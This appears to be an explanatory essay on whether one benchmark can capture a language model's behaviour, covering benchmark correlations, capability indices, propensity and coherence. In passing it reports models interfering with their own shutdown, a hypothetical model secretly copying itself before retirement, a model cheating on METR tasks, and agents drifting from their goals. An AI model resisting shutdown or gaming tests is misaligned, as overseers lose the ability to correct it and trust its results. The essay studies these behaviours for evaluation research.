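# Can a single benchmark capture how a language model behaves, or are separate environments needed?

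## What are benchmarks, environments and behaviour?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Companies build assistants on these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, work alone for long stretches. People test models to choose between them or to judge whether one is safe to release, usually by giving every model the same questions and counting the right answers. Some researchers doubt that this is enough, so they put models in charge of something, often a small simulated business, and watch what happens over months of simulated time.

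In the first kind of test, a model might answer 1,000 separate questions. Question 400 is the same whatever the model wrote for question 399, and a mistake only lowers the score by one point in a thousand. The same model might instead run a simulated shop for a year. If it fails to reorder its best-selling drink in late March, nothing goes wrong that day, but in April the shelf is empty, the daily costs continue, and there is less cash to buy stock for May. Nothing marks the March decision as an error, so the model has to trace the problem back from the shop's shrinking balance in April.

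Simulated shops of roughly this kind exist. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a model a vending machine and $500, and charges it $2 a day. The model finds wholesalers, orders by email, waits a few days for delivery, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each of these jobs is deliberately easy, and the difficulty is meant to lie in keeping all of them going for a long time. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the model ¥100,000 and a calendar year on a simulated Chinese online marketplace. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store where each sale immediately takes cash out of the account to buy the product from a supplier, while any refund or bad review comes later and lowers the store's rating, which reduces future demand.

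### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, add that the tasks and the rule together stand for something more general. Their example is GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems. The task is to give a short answer, and the rule is an exact match with the correct one. Researchers use these to learn about multi-step mathematical reasoning. A suite is several benchmarks or environments reported together.

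An environment is a setting that responds to a model's actions and whose later states depend on them. Shi and colleagues describe their store as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard formal description of acting on incomplete information. At each hour t, the store has a state sₜ, which includes the clock, the cash, the product listings and the orders under way. The model takes actions aₜ, and the probability of each possible next state, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), depends on both the current state and those actions. In a set of 1,000 separate questions, no answer affects a later question. The model sees only part of the store's state, since future demand and pending refunds stay hidden until they take effect. It can act every 12 hours, or 730 times over the 8,760 hours of a year. It is scored only once, at the end, on the sum of the cash, the deposit, the money in transit and the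 money that customers still owe.

So an environment's score usually depends on its final state, which can differ from what the model reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an assistant that says it has booked a flight. The score depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

An environment can also be a benchmark. For example, if every model starts with the same simulated shop and the same money, and a fixed rule turns the final balance into a score, the environment is also a benchmark with a single very long task. The dispute over single benchmarks is therefore partly about benchmarks made of separate questions and partly about relying on any one test, including a long simulation.

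A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness: the software around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions. People call the combination of model and harness an agent. In Vending-Bench the harness passes the model the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history at each step, plus a scratchpad and two other stores in which it can keep notes. An order from weeks earlier has dropped out of view unless the model wrote it down and thinks to look. A different harness would set a different problem, which is why Anthropic describes the evaluation of an agent as a test of the harness and the model working together. Shi and colleagues ran each of eight models under two harnesses, one with little more than the store's own 26 tools and one that added planning, code execution and a memory system. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the software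 that administers and grades a test. That is a separate thing.)

A run is one complete attempt by a model in an environment. Models do not produce the same text every time, and a small difference in a shop's first week can grow, so evaluators repeat the run. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the model failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Vending-Bench 2* that each run of the successor test covers a full simulated year and that the score is the average final balance of five runs. Five balances are far fewer results than 1,000 marked answers, even if each took a lot of work to produce.

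### Capability and propensity

"How a model behaves" can refer to its capabilities or its propensities. A capability is something a model can do when it tries, such as working out from last month's sales how many cans to order. A propensity is what a model tends to do when several actions are open to it. For instance, a model may be able both to admit to a customer that a delivery is late and to make up an excuse, and its propensity is which of these it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give another example in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*: a model may know how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers makes the same distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, developers have to consider not only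 capabilities but also propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (state invented things as fact).

The two also behave differently as quantities. Item response theory, a method from human testing, models the chance that a test taker with capability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where a sets how sharply success rises as θ passes b. More capability never lowers the chance. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for propensities, where too much can hurt as well as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only while θ lies inside a band. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the sure $10, a reckless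 one goes for the $500, and both miss the best choice. If an evaluator only counted correct choices, two models with opposite tendencies could get the same score.

A further difficulty is that researchers cannot observe a propensity directly and have to infer it from behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows how one observed rate can fit several propensities. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than others do. It may have a weaker tendency towards self-preservation, or a weaker tendency to meddle with any process that humans have set up. The shutdown test cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they lead to different expectations about how the model will behave when a threat to it looks nothing like a shutdown.

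Capability and propensity are hard to tell apart in ordinary cases too. If a model running a vending machine lets it go empty, the model may have lost track of its stock, or it may be able to keep track but tend to wait instead of acting.

### Two ways for a test to be valid

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or honesty. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else. The idea comes from psychology, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain it with a personality questionnaire, where people whose answers suggest extraversion should also act extraverted when observed. Ecological validity is the degree to which a test result holds in the real settings of interest. Bean and colleagues count it as one aspect of construct validity, but the two are worth distinguishing because a test can do well on one and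 badly on the other.

When students sit a mathematics exam without a calculator, examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so that slips in multiplication don't distort a score meant to measure reasoning. Such an exam may measure that construct fairly well, but Bean and colleagues warn that results on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers. The exam may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a firm's accounts, which are full of larger numbers.

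Conversely, a realistic test may not measure the ability it is claimed to measure. Suppose a retailer replays last year's customer emails to a model and counts how many complaints the model resolves. The count might predict next month's results at that retailer very well. But it would be weak evidence of reasoning, because most of the emails may require only finding the right paragraph of the returns policy. The same problem can arise with simulated shops.

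### Three claims in one question

The question of whether a single benchmark can capture how a model behaves combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

One claim is that a single number summarises capability. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues question this using two hypothetical self-driving cars that complete the same share of their trips safely. The first is close to perfect in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The second crashes occasionally, apparently at random, in any weather. Their shared success rate doesn't help anyone decide when to let either car onto the road. Burnell and colleagues also point out that changing the mix of test items can easily change the total. An agent that finds its way to a reward in 50 of 100 trials scores 50%. If it then passes 1,000 added trials in which the reward is directly in front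 of it, it scores about 95% without navigating any better. These thought experiments don't show whether language models differ in this way. It would count against the claim if one model were reliably better than another on some tasks and reliably worse on others, so that the total predicted new results clearly less accurately than the separate scores did.

Another claim is that a single number, such as an honesty score, summarises propensity. Evidence against this would be a model that deceives less than its rivals in one setting and more than they do in another, although the incentives are the same in both. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to existing propensity scores because a single summary statistic depends on which situations went into it. They still want to measure propensity, by estimating it separately from what each situation calls for and then checking the estimate against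 tasks not used to produce it. If the estimate failed that check, that would count against even a carefully constructed summary number.

The remaining claim is that one environment is enough to test coherence, which comes in several kinds and is roughly the ability to keep actions consistent with a goal and with past events over a long run. The claim would be weakened if models ranked differently in two long environments by more than the variation between runs could explain, and weakened further if the difference traced back to something only one of the environments requires. Such differences in requirements are easy to find on paper. For example, the vending machine holds physical stock that can run out, while the store in MerchantBench holds none and buys each item after a customer has ordered it. However, most of the long business simulations are similar. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a simulation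 of vending operations, lists several with a single online store, one with up to four stores, one with a supermarket and one with a vending machine. Similar rankings across shops would support the claim less than similar rankings across a shop and, say, a long programming project.

Any of the three could be true while the others are false. Models might rank consistently from weak to strong on capability without having a fixed level of honesty. Coherence might be a single ability that any long environment reveals, yet have little to do with scores on separate questions. Even if one number summarised capability in general, a particular shop could measure it poorly, because the shop's quirks or chance variation across five runs hide the differences between models.

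Researchers lean towards one of two positions. One is that models rank so similarly across benchmarks that more tests add little. On this view, an extra test mostly costs money, and its oddities may add more noise than information. The other is that the setting shapes behaviour so much that a single test misleads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young defend a version of this second position for safety tests. They imagine a model that reads, in one short paragraph, that its company will retire it tomorrow, and then has to say whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent working in that company would come across the news, if at all, in a colleague's email about a software update, among other routine office information, and it would have tools with which to act. They see little reason to expect the model's answer to match what the agent would do.

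The first position is based mainly on scores, and so on capability, while the second is based mainly on choices. Both could be right within those limits. They conflict over the simulated shop, where the result depends on both ability and habit. People who hold the first position should expect the model that did better on the 1,000 questions to also finish the year with more money, while people who hold the second should expect that fairly often it won't.

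## How much can one number say about a language model?

People who think that extra tests add little can point to how often benchmarks agree. Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas, and worked out for every pair how similarly the two rank the models that have taken both. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 if the orders have nothing to do with each other, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different ones. (Epoch AI's notes on the analysis give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, but it would be odd if two mathematics benchmarks agreed less than a mathematics benchmark and a coding one.)

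A model's rank on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on another only slightly better than it predicts its rank in coding. Correlations for individual pairs of benchmarks are less reliable than the median, because some pairs have only five models in common. If two benchmarks rank five models identically and one model then moves two places on one of them, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.7.

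### The general factor

When scores on many tests rise and fall together, one underlying dimension may account for most of the differences between test takers. Psychologists call this dimension a general factor, and Charles Spearman proposed one for human intelligence in 1904. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores.

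A short calculation turns Epoch AI's correlations into a comparable percentage. Suppose there are n benchmarks, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at the same value r. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures the most variance. Since all the benchmarks are alike here, they all get the same weight. Each row of the correlation matrix contains a single 1 and n − 1 copies of r, so the first component has a variance of 1 + (n − 1)r out of a total of n. Its share is

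(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For n = 17 and r = 0.73, this is 12.68/17, or about 75%. Each of the other 16 components accounts for 1.6%. The real correlations vary from pair to pair, so 75% is a rough figure.

The share also falls toward r as the number of benchmarks grows. Four benchmarks would give 80% at r = 0.73, and would give 25% even if they were completely unrelated. The same correlations therefore look more impressive in a study of four benchmarks than in a study of forty.

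### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI cites this agreement as the reason for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict the score of a model m on a benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

This is the formula from item response theory again, applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question. C(m) is the model's capability, D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, and α(b) is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit above it scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but it soon becomes too easy for all of them.

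Ordinary averages would be hard to compare because most models have taken only some of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802. The formula lets them compare two models that share no benchmark. For example, an old model may have taken only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, while models from the years between have taken some of both, and their scores show how much harder the new tests are. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

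The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. If every capability and difficulty doubled and every slope halved, the predictions would stay the same. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI then rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI can convert a value such as 150, which means nothing by itself, into the score that a model at that level should get on each benchmark.

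For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions account for an average of 71% of the variance in the actual scores, rising to 81% for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues also used their capability estimates to predict a measure outside the index, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of this horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test.

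That is decent evidence that combining benchmarks removes noise. It's weaker evidence that models have a single ability, because capability estimates and time horizons have both risen steadily over the years, so a model's release date might predict its time horizon fairly well too. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't cleanly capture what a model can do, and that they chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative.

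### How release dates inflate the agreement

Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and this alone makes benchmark scores correlate. Suppose two old models score 10 and 12 on one benchmark, and 12 and 10 on another. Two new models score 80 and 82 on the first, and 82 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders. But across all four models, the rank correlation is 0.6, and the ordinary correlation, which accounts for the size of the gaps, is above 0.99.

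Epoch AI warns that the correlations it reports between benchmarks depend on which models are compared. The models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models from December 2024 or later, so it could more easily rank them differently than other benchmarks do. Somebody choosing between this year's models cares about comparisons between models released close together.

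Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. Across 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77% of the remaining variance, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So release dates inflate the general factor, but they don't fully explain it in these data.

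Krakauer also compared models of roughly the same age. The first component's share was 92% among seven models from the year up to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. A version of the analysis with only four benchmarks includes a third group, the models released from September 2024 onwards, such as OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before they answer. In that version, the share fell from 92% to 80% and then to 64%. He thinks developers used to take the same approach, making models bigger, and that the models became more specialised once developers tried different things.

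The 64% is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to see how large a first component chance would produce. With seven models and four benchmarks, it reached 64% in one shuffle out of twenty, and with four models it would reach that level more often. He acknowledges in his appendix that the last group is too small to test. The earlier decline is based on more data, though still only seven models per group. High scores on old benchmarks could also explain that decline. As models approach full marks, the remaining differences between them are mostly noise, so correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before.

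A share of 77% among models released within six months of each other is still a strong general factor, well above the human range, although using only five benchmarks helps raise it. But those models are from 2024. The analyses described here either mix models from several years or stop well before 2026, so they don't show how closely benchmark results agree for the models people are choosing between now. I expect somewhat less agreement, if only because noise matters more when models' scores are close together.

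### Evidence for more than one dimension

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found evidence for a single dimension in a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Only one factor was larger than chance would produce, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark was strongly related to it. The researchers see this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

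Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, found a possible second dimension in the data behind the index. The first component explained about half of the variance, and all its large weights were positive. The second was only slightly larger than would be expected from random data. Models that rank high on it do well at computer use and office tasks, and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights told Burnham that the component was simply Claude. The five highest-ranked models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

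The index also mispredicts how some models do on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its capability estimate predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A buyer choosing a coding model by the index alone would miss these differences. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

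Other researchers find many more dimensions. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, dialogue and legal questions, and extracted eight factors. These included understanding long documents, following instructions and graduate-level reasoning. Two of the models had almost the same rating (1,322 and 1,316) on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, but quite different profiles across the eight factors.

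Part of the gap between one factor and eight comes from how each study decided how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept factors that explained more variance than a single task does, up to 85% of the total, a rule that tends to keep too many factors in small samples. Haznitrama and colleagues instead compared their factors with chance. The studies also used different tasks, and a wider range of tasks can reveal more factors. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is a practical choice for their tasks, not the one correct number.

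A single scale is harder to defend when the comparison includes people as well as models. Most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single order of difficulty fits both. A four-axis extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built in 2026, separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, although some of that improvement probably comes from including people in the data. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the four axes also depend on assuming that experts do at least as well as average people and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Without these assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of axes.

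### What the general factor might be

Even a very large first component doesn't show that models have one general ability. Burnham describes two worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at all sorts of tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. He takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

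For an evaluator, the difference matters most on unusual tasks. In the deep world, a model with a high index value should also be good at running a vending machine, even if no developer had vending machines in mind. In the contingent world, it would be good at this only if its developers had trained it on something similar. Burnham suggests testing this with a benchmark of an unusual skill, but it's hard to know which skills are unusual for a model when its training data are secret.

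Size could also produce a general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a factor derived from scores alone reflects size but gets labeled an ability. Kearns built a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the capabilities predicted scores on held-out benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that uses size and scores but doesn't allow for error. If this is right, the single number can still rank models, but it doesn't identify an ability that would explain the ranking.

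Haznitrama and colleagues built something close to Burnham's unusual benchmark by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly rechecking any, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without notice. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but the picture version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true value of the lower correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so it is weak evidence of an exception to the general factor.

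Interactive tests give similarly tentative evidence. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compares two large question-and-answer benchmarks with a set of dialogue games, such as Taboo and Wordle, each of which is a small environment. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, got similar results on the benchmarks but very different ones on several of the games. Tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both kinds of score, while tests of working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the game scores.

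People who favour separate environments would expect this sort of result, but the study covers only eight models, all small or mid-sized by current standards, and none could reason step by step before answering. With so few models, one correlation can be statistically significant and another not, even if there is no real difference between them. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

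### ADeLe: abilities defined in advance

These methods all derive their dimensions from differences between models. ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with demand levels", starts with the tasks instead. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Nature, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues define 18 scales before looking at any scores. The scales cover areas such as reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences. Each has a written guide describing what a task at each level requires.

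First, the language model GPT-4o uses the guides to rate how much each question demands on every scale. A question about a chemical reaction might need a lot of scientific knowledge but little attention. The researchers then plot, for each scale, how often the model being tested succeeds at each level of demand. Success usually falls as demand rises, and the level at which it falls shows the model's ability on that scale. Finally, they train a separate program to predict from a question's 18 ratings whether the model will get it right.

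The ADeLe Team tested these predictions on 15 models. It measured the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The values ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from tasks the program had already seen, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for tasks it hadn't seen. The small drop is impressive because a benchmark average can't show which questions in a new task a model will fail. An evaluator could also use the ratings to pick tests for a particular job.

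The team also used the ratings to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those their questions actually require, and gave nine of the benchmarks a validity of 0%. If benchmarks with different labels require many of the same abilities, some of the agreement between them comes from that overlap.

The ADeLe Team objects to factor analysis for two reasons. First, it can only find abilities on which the tested models differ. If every current model can write grammatical English, grammar explains none of the differences in their scores and no grammar factor appears, even though many tasks depend on it. The same happens with an ability that every model lacks. Factors can therefore appear and disappear as new models replace old ones, whereas the structure of human abilities is fairly stable. Second, the benchmarks are too few and too similar to represent everything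 a model might have to do. The team thinks these two problems explain why one study found three factors, another found one and Burnham found two. It adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same weakness, because a model's score on the index depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.

Epoch AI refits all the values in its index whenever new results arrive, and acknowledges that a model's value may shift slightly even if the model's own results haven't changed. Such shifts wouldn't matter much to somebody who only wants to know which of two models is stronger, but they would matter more to a regulator who wrote a fixed value into a rule.

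ADeLe also has weaknesses. People chose the 18 scales, and a different group might have chosen others, although the team reports that the starting list matters little as long as its predictions are tested. The ratings come from a language model, which may misjudge what a question requires. The 15 models all came out before the team first released its results in March 2025, and the team says AI has advanced a great deal since then.

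The two approaches also conflict less than they seem to. A general factor describes differences between models, while ADeLe's ratings describe differences between tasks. If every new model improved by one level on all 18 scales, one number would rank the models perfectly, and factor analysis would correctly find a single dimension. But to know whether the best model could handle its discharge letters, a hospital would also need to know how demanding the letters are on each scale.

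### What a capability scale leaves out

A capability index measures how far a model can get, assuming it gets there by doing the task. That assumption failed when METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

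The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Under the conversion Ho and colleagues fitted between time horizon and capability, that is a difference of 0.86 units, about the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A scoring decision can therefore change a model's estimated capability by as much as a generation of progress, though this only gives a sense of scale because the conversion comes from models with much shorter horizons.

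No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats fully separates its capability from its propensity to cheat. If these attempts count as successes, the score partly measures how good the model is at fooling the test. If they count as failures, the score may underrate a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving them out changes the mix of tasks, since models may cheat more on the hard ones. A user would learn more from two numbers, how often the model succeeds without cheating and how often it cheats, than from any of these three scores.

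Reporting several measures separately is an old idea. HELM, a suite that researchers at Stanford University released in 2022, gave separate results for each scenario, such as answering questions or summarising, and reported qualities such as bias and toxicity alongside accuracy. The models it originally tested are long out of date. Readers could see when a model was accurate but toxic, though they had to weigh up a large table of results themselves.

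A single number for propensity would need its own evidence, because the correlations above come almost entirely from tests of what models can do. Social and ethical judgement, one of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found, sounds closer to propensity, but a model can correctly judge that a lie is wrong and still tell one when it's running a shop. The ADeLe scales cover only capabilities so far, and *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the researchers behind the scales, lists propensities as a future extension.

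Zhou and colleagues cite work by Ren and colleagues that found scores on safety benchmarks to be related to scores on capability benchmarks. More capable models may behave better, or the safety benchmarks may partly measure capability. For example, a test of truthfulness might ask whether a common myth about history is true. A weaker model may repeat the myth because it doesn't know the answer, while a stronger model gets it right because it knows more history. The stronger model would then score higher for truthfulness even if it were just as willing to say something it knew to be false.

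Correlations may also be unsuitable for studying propensities such as caution. If moderately cautious models did best, as in the choice between bets that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, caution would strongly affect success but have almost no correlation with it. A better test would compare how often models of nearly equal capability deceive or cheat in several settings. If one model were consistently more honest than the others, an honesty score would be useful because it would measure a difference that the capability index does not.

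## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to be coherent?

A model that runs a shop for a year can go wrong in different ways. It might try to increase sales when its instructions were to make a profit, or reorder drinks that are already on their way. It might make money in three runs of the same shop and go bankrupt in two others. People call all of these failures incoherent, but a model can have one without the others, and a test that reveals one may be unable to reveal another.

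Coherence can mean at least five properties: keeping a goal over a long run, keeping an accurate record of the world, giving the same answer on repeated attempts, choosing consistently between options, and acting the same way when only the wording of a problem changes.

### Keeping a goal

A model keeps its goal if its actions late in a run still serve the aim in its original instructions. Researchers call the failure to do so goal drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall task. For example, an agent may keep searching a topic after finding what it needs. In a team of agents, a checker may reject correct answers because it puts its own role above the team's task. Each step can look reasonable on its own, so an evaluator has to compare a whole stretch of actions with the original goal.

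Testing whether a model keeps to its goal requires a long run and something that pulls the model away from that goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a stock-trading simulation in which agents had to maximise a hedge fund's profits. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but when they were given a history in which weaker agents had already drifted, they often continued the drift. An evaluator who starts every run with a clean history would miss this. A shorter test may not help much either, since a model's ability to rank conflicting instructions by authority poorly predicted its resistance to drift.

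### Keeping track of the world

An agent acts on what it believes about the world, which may be wrong. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, write the hidden state of the environment at time t as xₜ and the agent's belief about it as bₜ. After each action aₜ and new observation oₜ₊₁, the agent updates its belief:

bₜ₊₁ = Bel(bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁).

If a machine holds 12 cans but the model's record shows 40, the record is wrong, even if the model's emails sound sensible. The error becomes visible when the model does something that would make sense only with 40 cans, such as skipping an order. A test can reveal this error if some facts change out of the model's sight and the test logs the true state. If the harness prints the full inventory before every decision, the model hardly needs its own record.

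Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a scene in a computer-generated world can look continuous as the camera moves, but an object in it may not persist if it is out of view for a long time.

Agents also need to predict what their actions will do. According to Chu and colleagues, a good simulation of the world must stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly to changes in the action, and obey the rules of its domain. A model can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. It could forecast next month's sales plausibly but give the same forecast whether the price is $1 or $5. Another model could respond to the price but predict sales of more cans than the shop can get.

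### Giving the same answer on repeated attempts

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency under identical conditions: whether the agent succeeds each time, whether it takes a similar path, and whether it uses similar amounts of money and computing. Two runs may both refund the right customer but only one checks the receipt first, and an auditor might care about that difference.

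The usual measure of consistent success is passᵏ, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that this equals pᵏ if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time.

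That drop is large, but if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 2% of the time (0.61⁸). The actual figure is much higher, presumably because GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The success rate alone doesn't show how predictable the failures are, as with the two self-driving cars that Burnell and colleagues imagine.

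Newer models still differ in this respect. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks, sorted into three tiers. GPT-6 Astra solved each task in the "C-stop" tier either all three times or never. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on that tier and steadier on "A-go", while Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "C-stop" than on "A-go". On "B-divert", 11 of 13 agents solved no task all three times, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. Failures on that tier tended to recur, so those agents were consistent in failing.

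### Choosing consistently between options

A model that prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. If it prefers z to x instead, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three can describe them. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score r and sets the probability of choosing x over y to σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that these scores can't represent a cycle, because r(x) > r(y) and r(y) > r(z) imply r(x) > r(z). Fitting such scores can still produce a ranking when a language model's choices are cyclic, so an evaluator also has to check how well the ranking matches the choices.

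A single ranking often fits a model's choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models in four areas, including countries and policies. The rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that between 95.7% and 100% of the triples it tested were free of cycles, depending on the model. Yet *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significantly more inconsistency than random noise around a single ranking would produce, in every combination of model and dataset it tested.

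These results can all be true, because the last one uses a stricter standard called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half of the time each, the standard requires it to choose x over z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Suppose a model chooses tea over coffee 90% of the time, coffee over juice 90% of the time, and tea over juice 60% of the time. Its preferences don't form a cycle, since it usually chooses tea over both other drinks and coffee over juice, but they fail the standard because it would have to choose tea over juice at least 90% of the time.

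Varying choices aren't necessarily irrational, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) explains. A model may have a fixed order of preference and sometimes make errors, or it may switch between orders. A model that uses the orders xyz, yzx and zxy equally often will choose x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each. Its overall choices form a cycle even though each order is consistent. An evaluator therefore needs to test every pair from at least three options, repeating each pair enough times to estimate how often the model chooses each option.

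A model whose preferences contain no cycles can still be inconsistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that adding a third option changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two over the other. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* is mainly about a gap between models' stated rankings and their behaviour, so a consistent set of stated preferences may be a poor guide to what a model will work for. Whether choices carry over between environments is a further question.

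### Acting the same way when a problem is reworded

A supplier who delivers 90% of crates intact breaks 10% of them, so a model that orders from the supplier under one description and avoids it under the other is responding to the description. Repeating the original question won't reveal this, because the model may give the same answer to each wording every time. The test needs pairs of problems with the same facts, actions and payoffs but different descriptions. Software testers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule about how results should compare after such a change, and *ReliabilityBench* applies the idea to agents' actions.

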